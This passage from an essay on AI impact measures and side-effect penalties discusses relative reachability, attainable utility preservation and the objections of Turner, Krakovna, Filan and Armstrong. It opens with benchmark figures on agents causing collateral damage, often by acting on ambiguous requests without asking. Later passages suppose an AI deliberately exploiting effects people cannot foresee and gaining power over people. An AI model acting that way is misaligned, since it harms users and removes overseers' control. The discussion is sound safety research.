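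Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%, though all the models tested predate the strongest current ones. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward a colleague's email when two emails matched the description. In 38.8% of those runs, the model acted without asking which one the user meant.

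This is a small-scale version of choosing features. It works because an office database has a limited number of entries and the user's permission settles which ones the agent may change. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that the count measures departures from permission, not harm. *HarvestBench* (2026) starts from a harm instead. Its designers had to decide that animals matter, and it tests whether agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that their task never mentions.

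### Whether impact is about the state of the world

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues that comparing world states is the wrong way to define impact. People call an event a big deal when it changes their ability to get what they want. Losing your keys, failing an important exam or going blind changes very few objects in the world, but each can matter enormously to you. In a related discussion, Turner imagines rotating a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach or restore. Under relative reachability, this has the greatest possible impact because no state with the shell in its old position can be reached anymore, yet ruining the Earth would matter far more to everyone who lives there.

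According to Turner, a description of the world only has to be detailed enough to represent what someone cares about, and further detail makes no difference. This is right about a person with fixed goals. If you want a vase and don't mind its colour, adding colours to the description doesn't change your ability to get one.

AUP isn't given the person's goals, however, so it has to use auxiliary goals instead. Victoria Krakovna replied that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules, since there are so many more molecules than vases. The penalty would then mostly measure things nobody cares about.

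In a room with one vase and 1,000 grains of sand, the average penalty for sweeping out 500 grains can change by a factor of 500 depending on how we describe the sand. Suppose each auxiliary goal gives the presence of the vase and of each grain a random value, positive or negative, drawn from the same distribution. The agent can always throw an item away later, so losing an item reduces its ability to achieve a goal only if that goal gives the item positive value. Permanently sweeping 500 grains out of the window then has, on average, 500 times the penalty of breaking the vase. If we instead treat those grains as a single handful with one value drawn from the same distribution, the two penalties are equal on average.

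Krakovna considered making the agent unable to perceive molecules, as people are, but then it might also fail to notice a poisonous gas. She thought it more promising to choose auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what humans care about, or to learn from how people have already arranged their surroundings. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. Both approaches bring in human values, which she considered acceptable as long as they remain easier than learning those values in full.

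Stuart Armstrong's example of a bucket of water shows why it is hard to measure impact without some information about values. A robot knocks over a bucket that is in its way, then refills it from a tap. The original water contained traces of various salts. If people wanted the water for mopping the floor, the robot has restored everything that matters, but if they needed that exact mixture for an experiment, the robot has destroyed it. The water, the tap and the robot's options are the same in both cases, so a measure that depends only on those must assign both the same impact.

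An AI could tell the cases apart if its model of the world were good enough to include the experimenter's reaction, since people's wants are arguably physical facts too. But it would do so by learning what the experimenter wants.

### Butterfly effects

Daniel Filan raised a different worry about measures that ignore values. Any computer that does something important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. The computer also affects when people do things, and therefore whom they meet and which children they have. In the long run, every plan, including doing nothing, leads to a very different world. Filan suspected that an impact measure could work despite this only if it used a description of the world close to the one people use to judge it, and that anyone who had such a description could teach the AI human values directly.

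Turner asked how this worry fitted with the claim that AUP doesn't depend on the representation. Krakovna answered that invariance doesn't help, because any reasonable description of the world includes which people exist. Turner responded that separate "effects" are artefacts of how we describe the world, and asked what AUP would do if its only auxiliary goal were for the agent to stay switched on. Filan replied that the choice of auxiliary goals itself acts as a representation. If that representation is too unlike the one people care about, the penalty will either forbid everything useful or leave the harm unpenalized.

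Turner's example supports Filan's point. The birth of one child instead of another usually has no effect on whether the agent stays on, so this goal filters out most butterfly effects. It also filters out a poisoned reservoir, unless someone would switch the agent off because of it.

The agent's uncertainty partly solves this problem. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves apricots for breakfast to an undecided voter, which affects the vote and swings a very close election. They don't want to count this as a high impact, since nobody could have predicted it, and their formula compares only the probabilities of outcomes before the event. AUP also depends on what the agent can predict, because it uses expected rewards. If the agent can't foresee which children will be born because of its actions, its expectations hardly change.

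Krakovna objects that an AI might become able to foresee such effects when people can't. If the measure exempts them all, the AI can deliberately use them to achieve its goals. If it counts everything the AI can foresee, the penalty for an ordinary errand grows as the AI gets better at prediction.

### How much a measure can do without

Suppose we choose no coordinates and require the distance between two states to stay the same however we rename the states. We can rename any pair of different states as any other such pair, so all pairs must be equally far apart. Every action that changes the state therefore has the same impact.

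Relative reachability and AUP avoid this result because they depend on which actions lead to which states, not just on a list of states, and renaming the states doesn't change that structure. But the structure doesn't determine how finely to divide the states or how much each goal counts, and Armstrong's bucket example shows that two cases can share this structure but differ in importance. An impact measure can therefore avoid depending on labels or values if we fix some rule for dividing and weighting the states, but it will sometimes misjudge which impacts people would call large.

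We may still need to know only a little about values. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* suggests that small errors in auxiliary goals would do less harm than small errors in the main goal, because the agent doesn't maximize the auxiliary ones. Turner also isn't trying to prevent all side effects. He mainly wants to stop an AI from gaining so much power that people can no longer achieve their own goals. Since power helps with most goals, a penalty on gaining it should depend less on which auxiliary goals we pick than a penalty on breaking vases does.

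The penalty also has to leave the agent able to do something useful. Rohin Shah expects this requirement to conflict strongly with having a penalty that both ignores human values and prevents every catastrophe. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very large penalty weight μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI begins to act. They warn that a single step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, with no safe setting in between.
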